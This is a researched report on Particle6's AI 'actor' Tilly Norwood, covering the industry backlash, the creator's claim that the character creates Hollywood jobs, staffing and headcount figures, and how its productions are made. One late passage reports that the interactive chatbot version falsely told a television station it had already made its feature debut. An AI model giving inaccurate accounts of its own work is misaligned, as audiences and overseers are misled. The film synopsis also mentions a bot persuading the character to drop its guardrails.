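# Tilly Norwood and the claim that an AI actor creates Hollywood jobs

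## Who Tilly Norwood is and why the character caused a backlash

Tilly Norwood is a computer-generated character that the London production company Particle6 promotes as an actor. Eline van der Velden, who founded the company and created the character, told CBS News in July 2026 that Tilly Norwood creates work for people in the film industry, citing her own studio's hiring as evidence (*Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*).

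The remark was a response to a year of criticism from actors, unions and talent agencies, much of it unrelated to hiring.

### The creator and her companies

Van der Velden is a Dutch actor and comedian. Marie Claire's *Is Tilly Norwood the Most Dangerous “Actress” in Hollywood?* (April 2026) reports that she studied at Tring Park School for the Performing Arts in England, took two degrees in physics, and moved between acting and producing before she founded Particle6 in 2015. Her best-known role before Norwood was Miss Holland, a parody of beauty standards that she played for BBC Three. She told TVBEurope that she had always liked playing comic characters most, and that when she started using AI she was "shocked by what it could do" and wanted to show it to Britain's creative community.

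Particle6 now calls itself an "AI-first and AI-hybrid" maker of films and television, as quoted in CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. Its AI talent business, Xicoia, aims to create, manage and monetise digital stars for films, podcasts, brand campaigns and video games, according to the launch notice in Advanced Television's *Particle6’s Eline van der Velden launching AI talent studio* (2025). IBC reported an aim of more than 40 such personas, so Norwood is the first item in a planned catalogue. This matters for the argument about jobs because a catalogue for hire could displace many more people than one character in one film, which can displace very few.

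### Synthetic performers, digital replicas and motion capture

A synthetic performer is a computer-generated character that looks and acts like a person but does not depict any identifiable real performer. A digital replica, also called a digital twin, copies a particular performer's face, body or voice. Unlike a synthetic performer, a replica has an original who can refuse consent or ask for a fee. For example, the fashion chain H&M said in March 2025 that it would make AI twins of models. In Broadcast International's *Particle 6 wants AI creation Tilly Norwood*, Van der Velden predicted that real performers would probably have twins too, which could do retakes after the actor had moved on to another shoot.

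The company says Norwood is a synthetic performer, but Briony Monroe, a Scottish actor, has alleged that the character copies her likeness and mannerisms. She said she was consulting Equity, the British performers' union. If she were right, Norwood would be much closer to a replica, and there would be a real performer to pay.

Motion capture records a human performer's movements and expressions and uses them to drive a computer-generated character, so it still requires an actor. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on large amounts of existing material, can create a character without one. Particle6 has used both methods. It generated Norwood's first appearance from prompts and still images, but for a music video in March 2026 van der Velden "played" the character herself through motion capture, TheWrap reported.

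### From a comedy sketch to a feature film

Norwood appeared on Instagram in July 2025. At the end of that month, Particle6 released "AI Commissioner", a two-minute comedy sketch about the television business in which every performer is AI-generated. One of its jokes is about whether the new star can cry on Graham Norton's chat show. On the sketch's release, van der Velden told Broadcast International, "We want Tilly to be the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman". The interview also mentioned discussions about signing the character to a talent agency. Almost nobody in Hollywood noticed, and van der Velden told TVBEurope that British colleagues were "relaxed" about it.

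That changed on the last weekend of September, when she spoke at the Zurich Summit, the industry side of the Zurich Film Festival, and announced Xicoia. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that she also said agencies were interested in representing Norwood and that she expected to announce a signing soon. The trade site Deadline reported the agents' interest, and *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood* (Smith, 2025) then covered the story for Fortune.

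The only public evidence of the agencies' interest is van der Velden's word. She has declined to name them, according to Marie Claire, and WME, one of the largest agencies, said she had not approached it. The Contrarian's *Split Screen* quotes an agent for A-list actors who told Variety that "only one producer" had raised the character with them. Agents may still have called, but the report that started the dispute came from the person with the most to gain from it. The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA says AI "actor" Tilly Norwood is nothing of the sort* called the Zurich debut "little more than a publicity stunt". Van der Velden has since partly agreed, telling Reuters in July 2026 that "Tilly was made to be a talking point" (Halliwell, 2026, *Creator defends AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood after feature film backlash*).

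Actors responded within hours or days. Melissa Barrera hoped that clients would drop any agent who signed the character, and Natasha Lyonne called on the guilds to boycott the agency. When a podcast host asked Emily Blunt to read out a report on Norwood, she said, "Good Lord, we're screwed", and begged agencies to stay away. Eiza González called the project "horrific and terrifying". Chelsea Edmundson was not surprised that the first major AI actor was a young woman "that they can fully control". Mara Wilson, who starred in *Matilda* as a child, has raised the same objection. The director Luca Guadagnino, quoted in The Week's *Is the first AI ‘actor’ the beginning of Hollywood’s existential crisis?*, saw the end of the industry as we know it. Whoopi Goldberg was calmer, saying "Bring it on" on her television show. She added that people's faces and bodies still moved differently from the AI's,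 though perhaps only for another two or three years.

Van der Velden responded that Sunday with a statement on Instagram and turned off the comments. She wrote that Norwood was "a creative work—a piece of art" and not a replacement for a human being. She said the character represented "experimentation, not substitution", and that people should judge AI characters as their own genre.

Unions and talent agencies joined the backlash on Tuesday 30 September. SAG-AFTRA, the US union that represents about 160,000 screen performers and other media workers, said it was "opposed to the replacement of human performers by synthetics" and reminded producers of their duties under its contracts. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood* reproduces the statement. Equity and its Canadian counterpart, ACTRA, also condemned the character. Richard Weitz, co-chairman of WME, ruled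 out representing Norwood, saying "We represent humans". Leslie Siebert, president of the Gersh agency, called the creation frightening and said Gersh would not sign it either. But WME's president, Mark Shapiro, thought an AI actor would come along at some point, according to TheWrap's *WME Won’t Sign AI Actress Tilly Norwood, Leaders Say* (2025), and Siebert expected the question to keep coming up.

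Over the following months, van der Velden moved away from the Johansson comparison. When ABC News asked her about it in December, she said that taking actors' jobs was "absolutely not my plan" (Good Morning America, *Creator of AI actress Tilly Norwood responds to fears*, 2025). In March 2026, shortly before the Oscars, Particle6 released the music video "Take the Lead", in which the character sings that AI is "not the enemy, it's the key". Van der Velden told TheWrap at the time that Hollywood directors were "working" with Norwood and that audiences would see the character act within a couple of months. As of April, according to Marie Claire, the character had yet to book a real part.

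On 6 July 2026 Particle6 announced that it had created a leading role for Norwood in *Misaligned*, a feature-length comedy-drama. The character lives in a digital "Tillyverse" with no body and no childhood of its own, "only access to everyone else's", until a rogue bot persuades it to abandon its guardrails (Stein, 2026, *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut 'Misaligned'*). The line about everyone else's childhood echoes the critics' complaint that the software draws on other people's lives and work. Particle6 plans to combine conventional film-making with AI-generated material, and says it will recruit directors, writers and editors from the wider industry (Drop Media, 2026, *Particle 6 begins development on AI feature film Misaligned*).

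This announcement renewed the criticism and led to the jobs claim later that month. The film was barely under way at that point. Halliwell reported that Particle6's tools could generate at most 30 seconds of video at a time, and van der Velden hoped to finish the film within a year. She said that well-known Hollywood directors, writers and actors had joined, but withheld their names because of the likely backlash, so outsiders cannot check this claim either.

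In September 2026 she took Norwood back to Zurich. She said the character had received an enormous number of offers over the past year, but that she was keeping it out of traditional films, according to Nieuws.nl's *AI-actrice Tilly Norwood krijgt 'veel aanbiedingen'* (2026). If she holds to that, Norwood will not compete with human actors for parts in conventional productions. Human actors could still lose work if films built around AI characters drew money or viewers away from conventional ones.

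Van der Velden has presented the same character as a future film star, a piece of art and a source of jobs. Particle6 also describes the character as "an awareness project" on its *Tilly Norwood* website, where it calls for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure. The character could be all of these, but the descriptions create different expectations about employment. An artwork mostly gives work to the people who make it, whereas a star takes leading roles that someone else might have had.

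### What the critics object to

Some of the anger is about lost work. SAG-AFTRA accused the character's makers of using "stolen performances to put actors out of work". The producer Charlie Fink, interviewed for NPR's *Could 'the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman' be an AI avatar?*, thought actors were right to be afraid. He expected "a ton of synthetic actors", though not in top films, and NPR judged background and voice performers more at risk than stars. The worry extends beyond actors. Lisa Zambetti, a casting director who helps her profession's society plan for AI, pointed out to Marie Claire that a digital character needs no casting director, make-up artist, costumer or driver. Van der Velden's jobs claim addresses this complaint, and hiring records and employment figures can test it.

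Critics also object to how the software was trained. The union says that the program behind Norwood was trained on the work of countless performers "without permission or compensation", and the Oscar winner Ariana DeBose made the same charge to NPR. Van der Velden's reply has shifted. In July 2025 she told Broadcast International that payment for training was a matter between technology companies and rights holders, and that she does not ask directors she hires whether they paid for every influence. A year later she told Reuters that she had built Norwood with publicly available tools, had limited visibility into their training data, and thought "we just have to accept that it's been trained on all of us". She added that Particle6 forbids staff to upload copyrighted content without consent.

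That concedes most of the factual point but leaves the moral one unresolved. Job figures can't resolve it, because even if Particle6 hired a thousand people, the performers whose work went into the tools would still have received nothing for it.

Another objection concerned the worth of human performance. Blunt spoke of losing "our human connection". Wilson told Marie Claire about rewatching *Wallace & Gromit* and delighting in the thumbprints on the clay. Jenelle Riley of Variety called Norwood an "attractive face that can repeat lines" and thought that using the word "actor" for the character insulted the profession. Van der Velden answers that people have always felt for invented figures, including cartoons, and that they care about the story, not "whether the star has a pulse". Part of this is a disagreement about values that no study will settle, but researchers can measure whether viewers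 respond to an AI lead as they do to a person.

The union argues both that audiences have no interest in computer-generated performers and that such performers will put actors out of work. These claims are in tension, because a character nobody wants to watch poses little threat to actors' jobs. Fink's and NPR's remarks suggest that both could be true, because viewers may insist on a human star but hardly notice whether the extras are human.

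### Counting jobs

When van der Velden points to the people she has hired, she is describing gross job creation, which counts hires without subtracting work lost elsewhere. Net job creation subtracts the work lost because of the same change. Calculating it requires knowing what would have happened without the change (the counterfactual), such as whether anyone would have made the film at all.

Suppose a studio makes a short comedy series with an AI-generated cast and hires 12 people, including an actor who supplies the movements through motion capture. The series creates 12 gross jobs, but the net number depends on what would have happened to the series without AI.

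| Without AI, the series would have been ... | Jobs on that version | Net change, all workers | Net change, actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| never made | 0 | +12 | +1 |
| a cheap live-action show with 4 actors and 6 crew | 10 | +2 | −3 |
| a full live-action show with 8 actors and 22 crew | 30 | −18 | −7 |

The studio's payroll is identical in all three cases, so we can't tell from its hiring record alone which one is true. In the middle case the industry gains two jobs while actors lose three, so a producer and a performer could both describe the outcome accurately and still disagree about whether AI had created work. Van der Velden told Marie Claire that AI would help "get more projects greenlit", which in effect claims that the top row is the usual case. Zambetti's missing make-up artist and driver belong to the bottom row.

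## What the creator said about jobs, and what the company's staffing record shows

Van der Velden made the jobs claim in two interviews in July 2026, and it was stronger in the second. On 17 July, Halliwell reported for Reuters that Particle6 had increased its workforce six-fold in the past six months. Van der Velden said that people were wrong to expect traditional film-making to disappear, since photography had not ended painting. On employment she said only, "I hope to create lots of amazing jobs for creatives."

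Six days later, CBS News reported van der Velden's claim that Norwood had already allowed her to hire more staff. She said her studio had expanded a small team sixfold since she "leaned into AI", and that the new staff included actors. The headline reported her insistence that the AI actor was creating "Hollywood jobs", and the summary beneath it referred to "work for Hollywood creatives".

The growth figure was published along with the claims that Norwood caused the growth and that Hollywood benefits from it. Both reports paraphrase the creator's statement of the figure itself, and Reuters did not say how many staff the company had at the start or end of the period.

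### How the claim developed

Tilly Norwood's creator first responded to the backlash in September 2025 with a statement about art, but by November she was talking about employment. RightsTech's *Tilly Norwood Creator on Hollywood Backlash, Creating Jobs and Full AI Movies* (2025) summarises an interview with Variety in which she said that the character had affected no one's job and had taken a lot of human artistry, though of a different kind.

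On 27 November she went further and told Sky News that synthetic performers would get more actors working. Newsio (2025) reproduces the interview, in which she also said, "I don't want her to take real actors' jobs", and described AI entertainment as a separate genre where Norwood was meant to stay. She argued that AI shots can create work by rescuing productions that have run short of money, and said Particle6 had already done this for several projects.

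These two arguments don't support each other much. A character that stays in its own genre may leave existing acting jobs unaffected, but it doesn't create new ones for actors. The rescue argument is about AI-generated shots in conventional productions and doesn't depend on Norwood.

In December, van der Velden told The Hollywood Reporter that "we are creating new jobs", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Xicoia expands Tilly-verse with new creative roles as AI entertainment ambitions grow* (2025). At that point, her AI talent company, Xicoia, had only advertised the jobs, listing nine vacancies.

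She made the broadest version of the claim in March 2026, when she told TheWrap, "We're not taking anybody's jobs. We're creating jobs." Together, those sentences amount to a claim of net job creation, with no losses and some gains, but a payroll can only be evidence of the gains.

She has also made remarks that don't fit easily with the first. *IBC keynote Eline van der Velden on creating AI actor Tilly Norwood*, Webb's 2026 interview for the trade magazine FEED, reports her view that the biggest misconception about AI is that it will take everyone's jobs. She argued that a premium film still needs a range of departments, even if one person with a laptop can now make a whole film alone. But she also predicted that only people who can use AI in their work will stay employed, and said she could not rule out that AI would change the industry. This position is easier to defend than the one in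 TheWrap, and more modest, because it allows that people who don't learn the tools will lose work.

Particle6 takes a similar line in the *Frequently Asked Questions* on its website. In response to the charge of replacing creative jobs, the company says that every production still needs directors, writers, editors and actors, and predicts that more possibilities "should mean more storytelling and more roles".

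The latest version of the claim dates from 1 December 2026. *Tilly Norwood studio adds Head of Character, Scripted Producer* (Creamer, 2026), in the trade magazine Televisual, quotes van der Velden's statement announcing new appointments: "Our team has grown six-fold in just over a year". This time the figure is in her own words, but it covers a different period.

### Whether the growth figures agree

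| Report | Date | Period of six-fold growth | Implied start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halliwell, Reuters | 17 July 2026 | "in the past six months" | mid-January 2026 |
| CBS News | 23 July 2026 | since she "leaned into AI" | unclear, perhaps as early as 2022 |
| Creamer, Televisual | 1 December 2026 | "in just over a year" | autumn 2025 |

The three can all be true only if the company's size followed a particular path. If the team had A people in autumn 2025 and J people in January 2026, then it had 6 × J in July according to Reuters and 6 × A in December according to Televisual. The December team is at least as large as the July team only if A is at least as large as J, which means the studio did not grow over the winter. If it had instead grown from three people in the autumn to four by January, it would have had 24 in July and 18 in December, a loss of a quarter of its staff during the expansion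 it was announcing.

It is quite plausible that the team didn't grow over the winter, since Xicoia listed its nine vacancies only in December and Particle6's senior appointments of this period came in March. If so, A and J are equal, and the team was about the same size in December as in July. But anything from 5.5 to 6.5 times the starting number rounds to six-fold, so with the same starting number, the team could have grown by up to 18% between July and December without changing the headline figure.

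Van der Velden may also have repeated a multiple she had used before and changed only the period, as people do in conversation. That wouldn't mean she invented the growth, but we couldn't tell whether the studio kept growing after July.

The CBS version depends on when she "leaned into AI". That could be around 2022, since she told Webb in 2026 that she had decided four years earlier to convert the company into an AI production studio. It could also be August 2023, when the company announced three appointments and strengthened its commitment to AI, according to Advanced Television's *Particle6 Productions makes 3 new hires* (2023). Another possibility is July 2025, when Norwood debuted. CBS and Reuters published within a week of each other, so their July headcounts must be nearly identical, and so must their starting headcounts. The studio would therefore have had about as many people on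 whichever date she meant as it had in January 2026.

### How many people six-fold means

The company's accounts suggest that its staff was small to begin with. Endole, a website that compiles British company filings, identifies the studio's legal entity as Particle Productions Ltd in its profile *Particle6*. Endole's *Particle Productions Ltd* lists three employees for 2024, one fewer than the year before. This figure excludes freelancers, because British companies report the average number of people on employment contracts over the year.

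The studio had three or four employees in 2023 and 2024, which fits the reading above that it stayed tiny for years after it took up AI and then expanded quickly in the first half of 2026. But nobody has published a headcount for January 2026 alongside the growth claim.

| Staff at the start | Staff after six-fold growth | Jobs added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 15 |
| 5 | 30 | 25 |
| 10 | 60 | 50 |

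The evidence is thin, but it favours the first two rows. The studio had only three employees in 2024, and the March music video opened with a statement that "18 real humans" had made it, according to Particle6's entry for the project on Creativepool, a networking site for the creative industries. The match with three times six is probably a coincidence, because a credit list can include freelancers and leave out staff who worked on something else. Still, the number suggests the studio could gather about 18 people for its biggest release so far. An increase of 15 to 25 jobs seems most likely.

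That is substantial for a company of this size, but it is roughly one new job for every 6,000 to 11,000 SAG-AFTRA members, so we can learn little about the industry from the growth figure, even if it is accurate.

Reuters referred to Particle6's "workforce", while CBS and Televisual referred to its "team". Neither word has a fixed legal meaning, which leaves some uncertainty about who was counted. The company uses freelancers, and some of its vacancies have been part-time or temporary. If the starting number counted only employees and the later number counted everyone working on a project, the multiple would overstate the growth.

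Company filings should eventually help. Endole gives 30 September 2026 as the deadline for the 2025 accounts, but that year ended before most of the reported growth. The 2026 accounts would be due in September 2027 on the same timetable. They will report an average headcount for the year, so a studio that grew steadily from three people in January to 18 in July and then stayed there would report about 14. If Xicoia employs its staff through a separate company, they will not appear in these accounts.

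The filings also leave unclear how the studio pays for its new staff. At the end of 2024, Particle Productions had total assets of about £240,000, down 37% in a year, and its net assets had halved to £147,000. Fifteen extra people at £40,000 each would cost £600,000 a year in salaries alone. The money must therefore have come from new clients, investors or both. Endole lists a share issue on 24 November 2025, two weeks before news of the nine vacancies. The issue may have raised outside money or only given shares to staff.

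C21Media's *Tilly Norwood prodco Particle6 plans to raise capital, eyes acquisitions* (2026) reported the company's plans on 3 December, so more investment may follow. Jobs funded by investors are real, but they last only if the revenue arrives. Acquisitions would also complicate later growth figures, because buying a company with 20 staff adds 20 people to the payroll without creating any jobs.

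### Whom the studio has hired

The 2023 appointments were to ordinary television jobs. Zoë Hustwitt came from BBC Studios as production manager, Daria Golubkova joined as a producer/director and Moses Rathbone as a production analyst. With the founder, they would make four people, which matches the staff figure for that year.

Digital Watch's *Tilly Norwood creator accelerates AI-first entertainment push* lists among the nine vacancies of December 2025 a senior "AI wizard-in-chief", someone to run social media and a junior comedy writer. According to Xicoia's advertisement, *Junior Comedy Writer*, the writer would produce sketches and social media posts for the "ever-growing 'Tilly-verse'" and develop the personalities of AI characters, using chatbots to try out ideas. The post was full-time and open to people with experience only in student productions, so it offered a human new creative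 work at a level where many people struggle to get started.

Particle6 has advertised other posts with salaries. Particle6's *Creative AI Producer* offered £45,000 and a bonus. A recent graduate could earn £24,000 to £26,000 in a six-month post that might become permanent (Particle6's *Film/TV AI Production Internship*). Particle6's *AI Video Motion Magician* offered £35,000 to £45,000, full-time or freelance, for someone who can edit, animate, grade and design sound. On a larger production, an editor, an animator, a colourist and a sound designer might split that work. The post is a job created at Particle6, but it also shows how AI-assisted production can need fewer people per film.

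Senior hires followed in March 2026. Mark Whelan, who had run social media expansion for Amazon Prime Video, became Xicoia's head of strategy and operations. Drop Media's *Particle6 AI talent studio Xicoia names Amazon alum Mark Whelan* (2026) calls him the business's first major hire. The trade magazine Broadcast reported that he had already worked briefly as a producer at Particle6. Two weeks later, Particle6 named Sarina Da Costa Gomez, a brand designer, as its first executive creative director. Broadcast reported that her first big task was to recruit designers, editors, advertising directors and AI technologists.

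The studio kept recruiting through the summer. On 30 June it advertised for a production and operations manager (Particle6, *Production Manager*) to run budgets and schedules, coordinate freelancers, and handle personnel matters and insurance. In August it was looking for a part-time documentary film-maker on a fixed-term contract.

On 1 December Jeremiah Krage became head of character and Laura Hafes the first scripted producer. C21Media's *Teletubbies alum Jeremiah Krage, producer Laura Hafes join Particle6* (2026) also reported the appointments. *Particle6 Productions jobs*, a feed from the television recruitment site The Talent Manager, gives 1 May as the closing date for a scripted producer, so Hafes's post had been open for some time. Van der Velden told Televisual that finding people with the right skills and "the desire to embrace AI" can be a challenge, and that she was still recruiting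 creative producers, AI film-makers and account managers.

She promoted three existing staff at the same time. Lottie Webb, a creative AI producer, became executive producer for the studio's film and television work, and Louise Duncan went from junior production manager to production manager. Both had been there for more than two years. Heather Mills, who has worked with van der Velden on and off for a decade, went from video editor to senior AI film-maker. The promotions added nobody to the payroll, but Mills's supports van der Velden's argument about retraining, since AI might have threatened her work as an editor and she now has a more senior job using it.

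Actors are harder to find in this record, but Krage is one. He played Tinky Winky in *Teletubbies* and a Cyberman in *Doctor Who*, and has worked in puppetry and motion capture. As a consultant, he helped shape the conversational style, personality and voice of an interactive version of Norwood, and he says good AI characters "need more performance skill, not less". His new post is creative work for a performer, but it isn't a film role.

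None of the vacancies described here was for an actor. That is weak evidence against CBS's report that the studio hired actors, because producers usually cast actors for one production at a time rather than employing them as staff. A staff count is therefore a poor measure of work for actors, and the credits of individual productions are a better one.

### Whether Norwood caused the growth

Some of these jobs, including the comedy writer's and Krage's consultancy, exist because of Norwood. Whelan's first task was to expand the character and its fictional universe. The documentary film-maker would shoot a behind-the-scenes film about Norwood, according to Xicoia's August advertisement, *Producer/Director*.

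Other posts have no such connection. Particle6 has a division for film and television and another for brands and advertising. It advertised for an *Integrated Producer* to lead a team working on several global advertising campaigns at once, and the advertisement describes the company's work without mentioning Norwood. Da Costa Gomez's background is in advertising and branding. Webb reports that Van der Velden has complained of a misconception that Particle6 is just Tilly Norwood. Stressing the studio's other business weakens her case for crediting its growth to the character.

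Van der Velden's best reply is that Norwood brings in that other business. Few production companies with three employees get coverage from Reuters, CBS and Sky, and a client who reads about the character may then order a commercial. Some clients are buying something very like Norwood, since she says the studio creates AI "brand ambassadors" for many of them. The company's history also supports her. It announced a greater commitment to AI in 2023, but its average staff fell from four to three the next year, so using AI was evidently not enough to make it grow. Its rapid growth came after Norwood had made it famous.

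But other things changed in the same months. The tools improved, and TheWrap noted in March 2026 that generative AI had only recently gained the motion capture capability used for the music video. The company may also have raised money. The announcement of one hire, *Particle6 appoints Da Costa Gomez as Executive Creative Director* (Bhavnani, 2026), describes a "wave of renewed interest" after the previous week's music video. Companies rarely find, interview and hire a senior executive in a week, so Particle6 had probably decided to expand its advertising work before the video appeared, though earlier publicity about Norwood could still have influenced that decision.

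Norwood probably contributed a good deal to the six-fold increase in Particle6's staff, through jobs working directly on the character and through publicity, but nobody outside the company knows how much of the increase this explains. Particle6 could make this clearer by disclosing how many of its staff work on Norwood and how many of its advertising clients first came to it because of the character.

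### London jobs and Hollywood jobs

Particle6 is a London studio, and most of its vacancies are for people who live within reach of the city. The comedy writer, scripted producer, production manager, creative AI producer and intern would all split their time between home and a London office. Applicants for the documentary post had to show they had the right to work in the United Kingdom. The video "magician" could work remotely, which might include working from Los Angeles.

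If "Hollywood" means the place, the hiring record offers almost no support for the claim in the CBS headline. Van der Velden's argument to Sky News was about Britain. She said that if people learned to use the tools, "especially in Britain, we can be that creative powerhouse". If that happened partly because productions moved from California to London, Hollywood would lose jobs to Britain.

People also use "Hollywood" to mean English-language film and television in general, and on that meaning van der Velden has a better case. Rob Minkoff, who co-directed *The Lion King* and directed *Stuart Little*, has signed up to develop a Particle6 project called *Storm Dogs*. Hafes has worked with the American director Alexander Payne and on series for Netflix and Amazon. The Hollywood figures whom van der Velden won't name are weaker evidence, because the Reuters report describes Particle6 as teaching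 them to use AI, which is not the same as employing them, and they may even be paying for the lessons. Minkoff's involvement is stronger evidence because outsiders can check it. If *Storm Dogs* goes into production with American writers, actors or crew, it will provide some of the evidence the claim now lacks.

### Jobs at the studio and jobs lost elsewhere

All the figures so far are for gross job creation, so they leave out anyone who lost work because a client chose Particle6 over a conventional producer.

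The company's own sales pitch gives reason to expect some job losses. On its home page, Particle6 offers nature footage "without the need for on-location shoots, cutting costs", and crashes and explosions without rigs or reshoots "at a fraction of the traditional cost". Answering a question about the environment, it says it does not need many of the things traditional productions rely on, such as travel, transport fleets and large sets. Van der Velden told Webb that, for example, a brand that wants an animal in the snow no longer has to fly to Lapland "with the whole crew". Much of the saving in each case comes from not paying drivers, set builders, stunt performers and camera crews.

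As a rough illustration, suppose a conventional commercial would have employed 30 people for two days, or 60 days of work. Fifteen new full-time staff working 220 days each would work about 3,300 days a year, as much as 55 such shoots. If Particle6's work caused clients to cancel more than 55 shoots a year, the industry would lose more days of work than it gained. A fairly small studio could therefore offset its own hiring without anyone there noticing, because the people who lost two days' work were never on its payroll.

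Her best reply is that many of those shoots would never have taken place. A small brand that cannot afford to film reindeer in Lapland, for example, would either generate them with AI or go without. If so, the crew loses no work and Particle6's staff gain a project. She makes the same argument about films that lack the last part of their budget, and has forecast a three-fold increase in production, according to Screen Daily's *Tilly Norwood creator on "fascinating" backlash*. Her argument holds for clients who cannot afford a crew, but Particle6 advertises lower costs to everyone, including clients who can, and has not published figures showing which kind is more common.

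Hiring from other employers also complicates the count. When Da Costa Gomez left her agency for Particle6, the industry as a whole gained a job only if the agency replaced her.

Van der Velden told Deadline, in an account quoted by Nieuws.nl, that she has turned down every traditional film role offered to Norwood. If those offers were genuine, she gave up income and left each role open to a human, which is a better answer to actors than any number of vacancies for producers and editors.

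However, it covers only traditional films. Particle6 also sells AI avatars that can "lead campaigns" for brands, and van der Velden told Webb that such characters would speak at live events. Human actors and presenters also earn money from commercials and corporate events. Van der Velden compares the characters to animation and calls them a new medium. That may be right for a cartoonish mascot, but an avatar made to look like a real person and present a product does work much closer to what human performers already do.

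## The work that goes into a Tilly Norwood production

Particle6 has released a comedy sketch and a music video with Tilly Norwood, made a set of test scenes, and launched a version of the character that can hold a conversation. It is also developing two feature films.

### How the character gets on screen

The work began with designing the character's face. *An Interview with Tilly Norwood (Part 1)*, a New York Times Magazine profile (Brodesser-Akner, 2026), describes how van der Velden told ChatGPT that they would create "the most famous actress" together, then typed in the features, skin and hair she wanted. Early results included a figure that looked like anime, a woman with three legs and another with six fingers on one hand. Her team found that simple prompts worked best, and chose the final face after about 2,000 attempts. Van der Velden told TVBEurope that this stage took months,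 and that working out the character's name, personality and backstory took months more.

The Ankler's *A Fascinating, Unsettling Conversation with Tilly Norwood’s Creator*, a November 2025 interview, says 15 people were involved. The figure is the interviewer's, but van der Velden did not dispute it. Since her company had only three employees in 2024, most of the 15 were probably freelancers or people who helped briefly.

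Once the character exists, each production needs a script and then shots. There are two ways to make a shot of Norwood. In the first, a producer types a description of the action, or supplies a still image to start from, and a video generator returns a short clip. Brodesser-Akner directed a breakup scene this way and had four versions within four seconds, "most of them passable, none of them great". A producer who dislikes a performance has to reword the prompt and try again. In the sketch, the generator stressed the wrong word in the line about crying on Graham Norton's show, and van der Velden told Broadcast International that she had to search for words to describe a more doubtful tone.

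The second method is motion capture. An actor plays the scene in front of ordinary cameras, without a suit or sensors, and software lays Norwood's appearance over the recording. Van der Velden told TVBEurope that you might "get lucky" with a prompt or you might not, so she combines the two methods.

With motion capture, a performer's age and looks no longer matter, which could help actors whom casting directors overlook. Van der Velden suggested to TheWrap that unknown actors could become famous by playing well-known characters this way. She also said she created Norwood because she wanted to play several characters herself. If other producers give one actor several parts, a story with six characters might employ only two or three actors.

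A voice generator such as ElevenLabs can supply the speech. People then choose clips, cut them together and repair them. On the sketch, they used one program to fix the audio, another to edit and adjust the colour, and two more to sharpen the pictures. They could also change a line of dialogue after seeing the footage, which on a conventional production might mean bringing the cast and crew back for another paid day.

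### Why a 30-second limit creates work

In July 2026, Particle6's tools could make clips of up to 30 seconds, so a 90-minute film would need at least 180 clips. If the team made ten attempts at each, someone would have to watch 15 hours of material to pick the best ones. The actual number of clips would be much higher, because most films cut to a new shot every few seconds.

The tools generate each clip separately, so the character's face, jacket and lighting may change slightly between clips, and someone has to notice and correct this. A script supervisor does similar work on a conventional set by tracking costumes, props and positions. IBM's *AI actor Tilly Norwood is getting a feature film* (2026) points out that different AI systems may produce different parts of the same performance, and recommends recording which model made each shot.

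A higher limit would remove some of this work. The same film would need as few as 18 five-minute clips, with 17 joins between them instead of 179. But longer clips are more likely to contain mistakes. If each 30-second stretch had a one-in-ten chance of a visible flaw, 90% of 30-second clips would be clean, but only about 35% of five-minute clips would be. Editors would still have plenty to repair until the tools also became more reliable.

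When Van der Velden announced her first feature, she said that AI needs "substantial amounts of human craft" and that this is "not a limitation of the technology". That is a reasonable description of writing, design and motion capture, which continue for as long as film-makers want control over the result. But the matching and repair are needed only because of the tools' limitations. She seems to expect that part of the work to shrink. She told Webb that people in China can already create scenes "at the push of a button", and told TVBEurope that she would not rule out a whole film made that way.

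### Who worked on each production

The two-minute sketch "AI Commissioner", from July 2025, employed very few people. Van der Velden estimated that it took her about a month. She used ten pieces of software, starting with ChatGPT, which she briefed on the audience and the television industry's jokes as she would have briefed a human writer. She revised the script after feedback from "lots of people", but Broadcast International mentions no paid writer. At one point the sketch had almost 20 characters, but they created no acting jobs because all of them were AI-generated.

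More people worked on "Take the Lead", the music video from March 2026. The 18 people in its opening credit include production designers, costume designers, prompters, editors and only one actor. Since van der Velden played Norwood, the video apparently gave no acting work to anyone outside the company. It did not employ a singer either, because the music generator Suno supplied the vocals. Van der Velden produced the song by feeding ChatGPT an essay she had written for Variety.

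The credit gives little indication of how much work those 18 people did. If each spent five days on the video, they worked 90 days in total, less than half a year's work for one full-time employee. At 20 days each, the total would be 360 days, or more than a year and a half's work. The credit also omits what they earned, whether they were already on the payroll, how long their contracts lasted and whom a conventional producer would have hired instead. Particle6 also has a reason to stress the human contribution, because van der Velden bases her claim to copyright in the character on the effort people put into it.

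The test scenes came closer to conventional drama. *An Interview with Tilly Norwood (Part 2)* (Brodesser-Akner, 2026) describes a pilot for a workplace drama by a director whose films have earned at least $250 million. The director, who spoke anonymously, flew to London to work with the studio. Van der Velden's team hired a director of photography, a costume designer and a composer, which supports her claim that AI productions use traditional skills. But the team also created two more AI performers, and van der Velden again played Norwood. The profile mentions no outside actor in the scenes.

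The interactive Norwood, which Particle6 launched in autumn 2026, involves a different kind of work. In the version Brodesser-Akner interviewed that spring, ChatGPT supplied the words, ElevenLabs supplied the voice, and conversational video software from Tavus combined them with a moving face. On the first day, the character's head kept changing shape and it paused for a long time before answering. Mark Whelan, the strategy chief, then read the transcript, adjusted the prompts and asked ChatGPT how to make the character more natural. Both problems had improved by the next day. Krage's consultancy work also went into the interactive version.

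Most of this work comes before the character appears in public. Unlike an actor, the software could in principle give a hundred interviews at once with no further performance from anyone, but in practice it still needs supervision. Van der Velden, Whelan and a publicist all sat with the laptop at the first interview. AV Club's *Tilly Norwood glitches out on Piers Morgan Uncensored* covers a malfunction in September, when the character began speaking Cantonese during a taping of Morgan's talk show. Later that month the character told a Los Angeles television station that it had "already made" its feature film debut, according to KYMA's *AI-generated actress on film debut and Hollywood backlash* (2026). The film was in fact still in development.

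Two of Particle6's television projects used AI without Norwood. For *Dragging Up the Past*, a British history programme presented by a drag artist, the studio animated a painting of Elizabeth I. It also made *Straten van Toen* ("Streets of the Past"), a ten-part series for the Dutch History Channel that combines a human presenter in real streets with AI-generated views of the same places centuries ago. The executive who commissioned the series told Brodesser-Akner that it would not have existed without AI.

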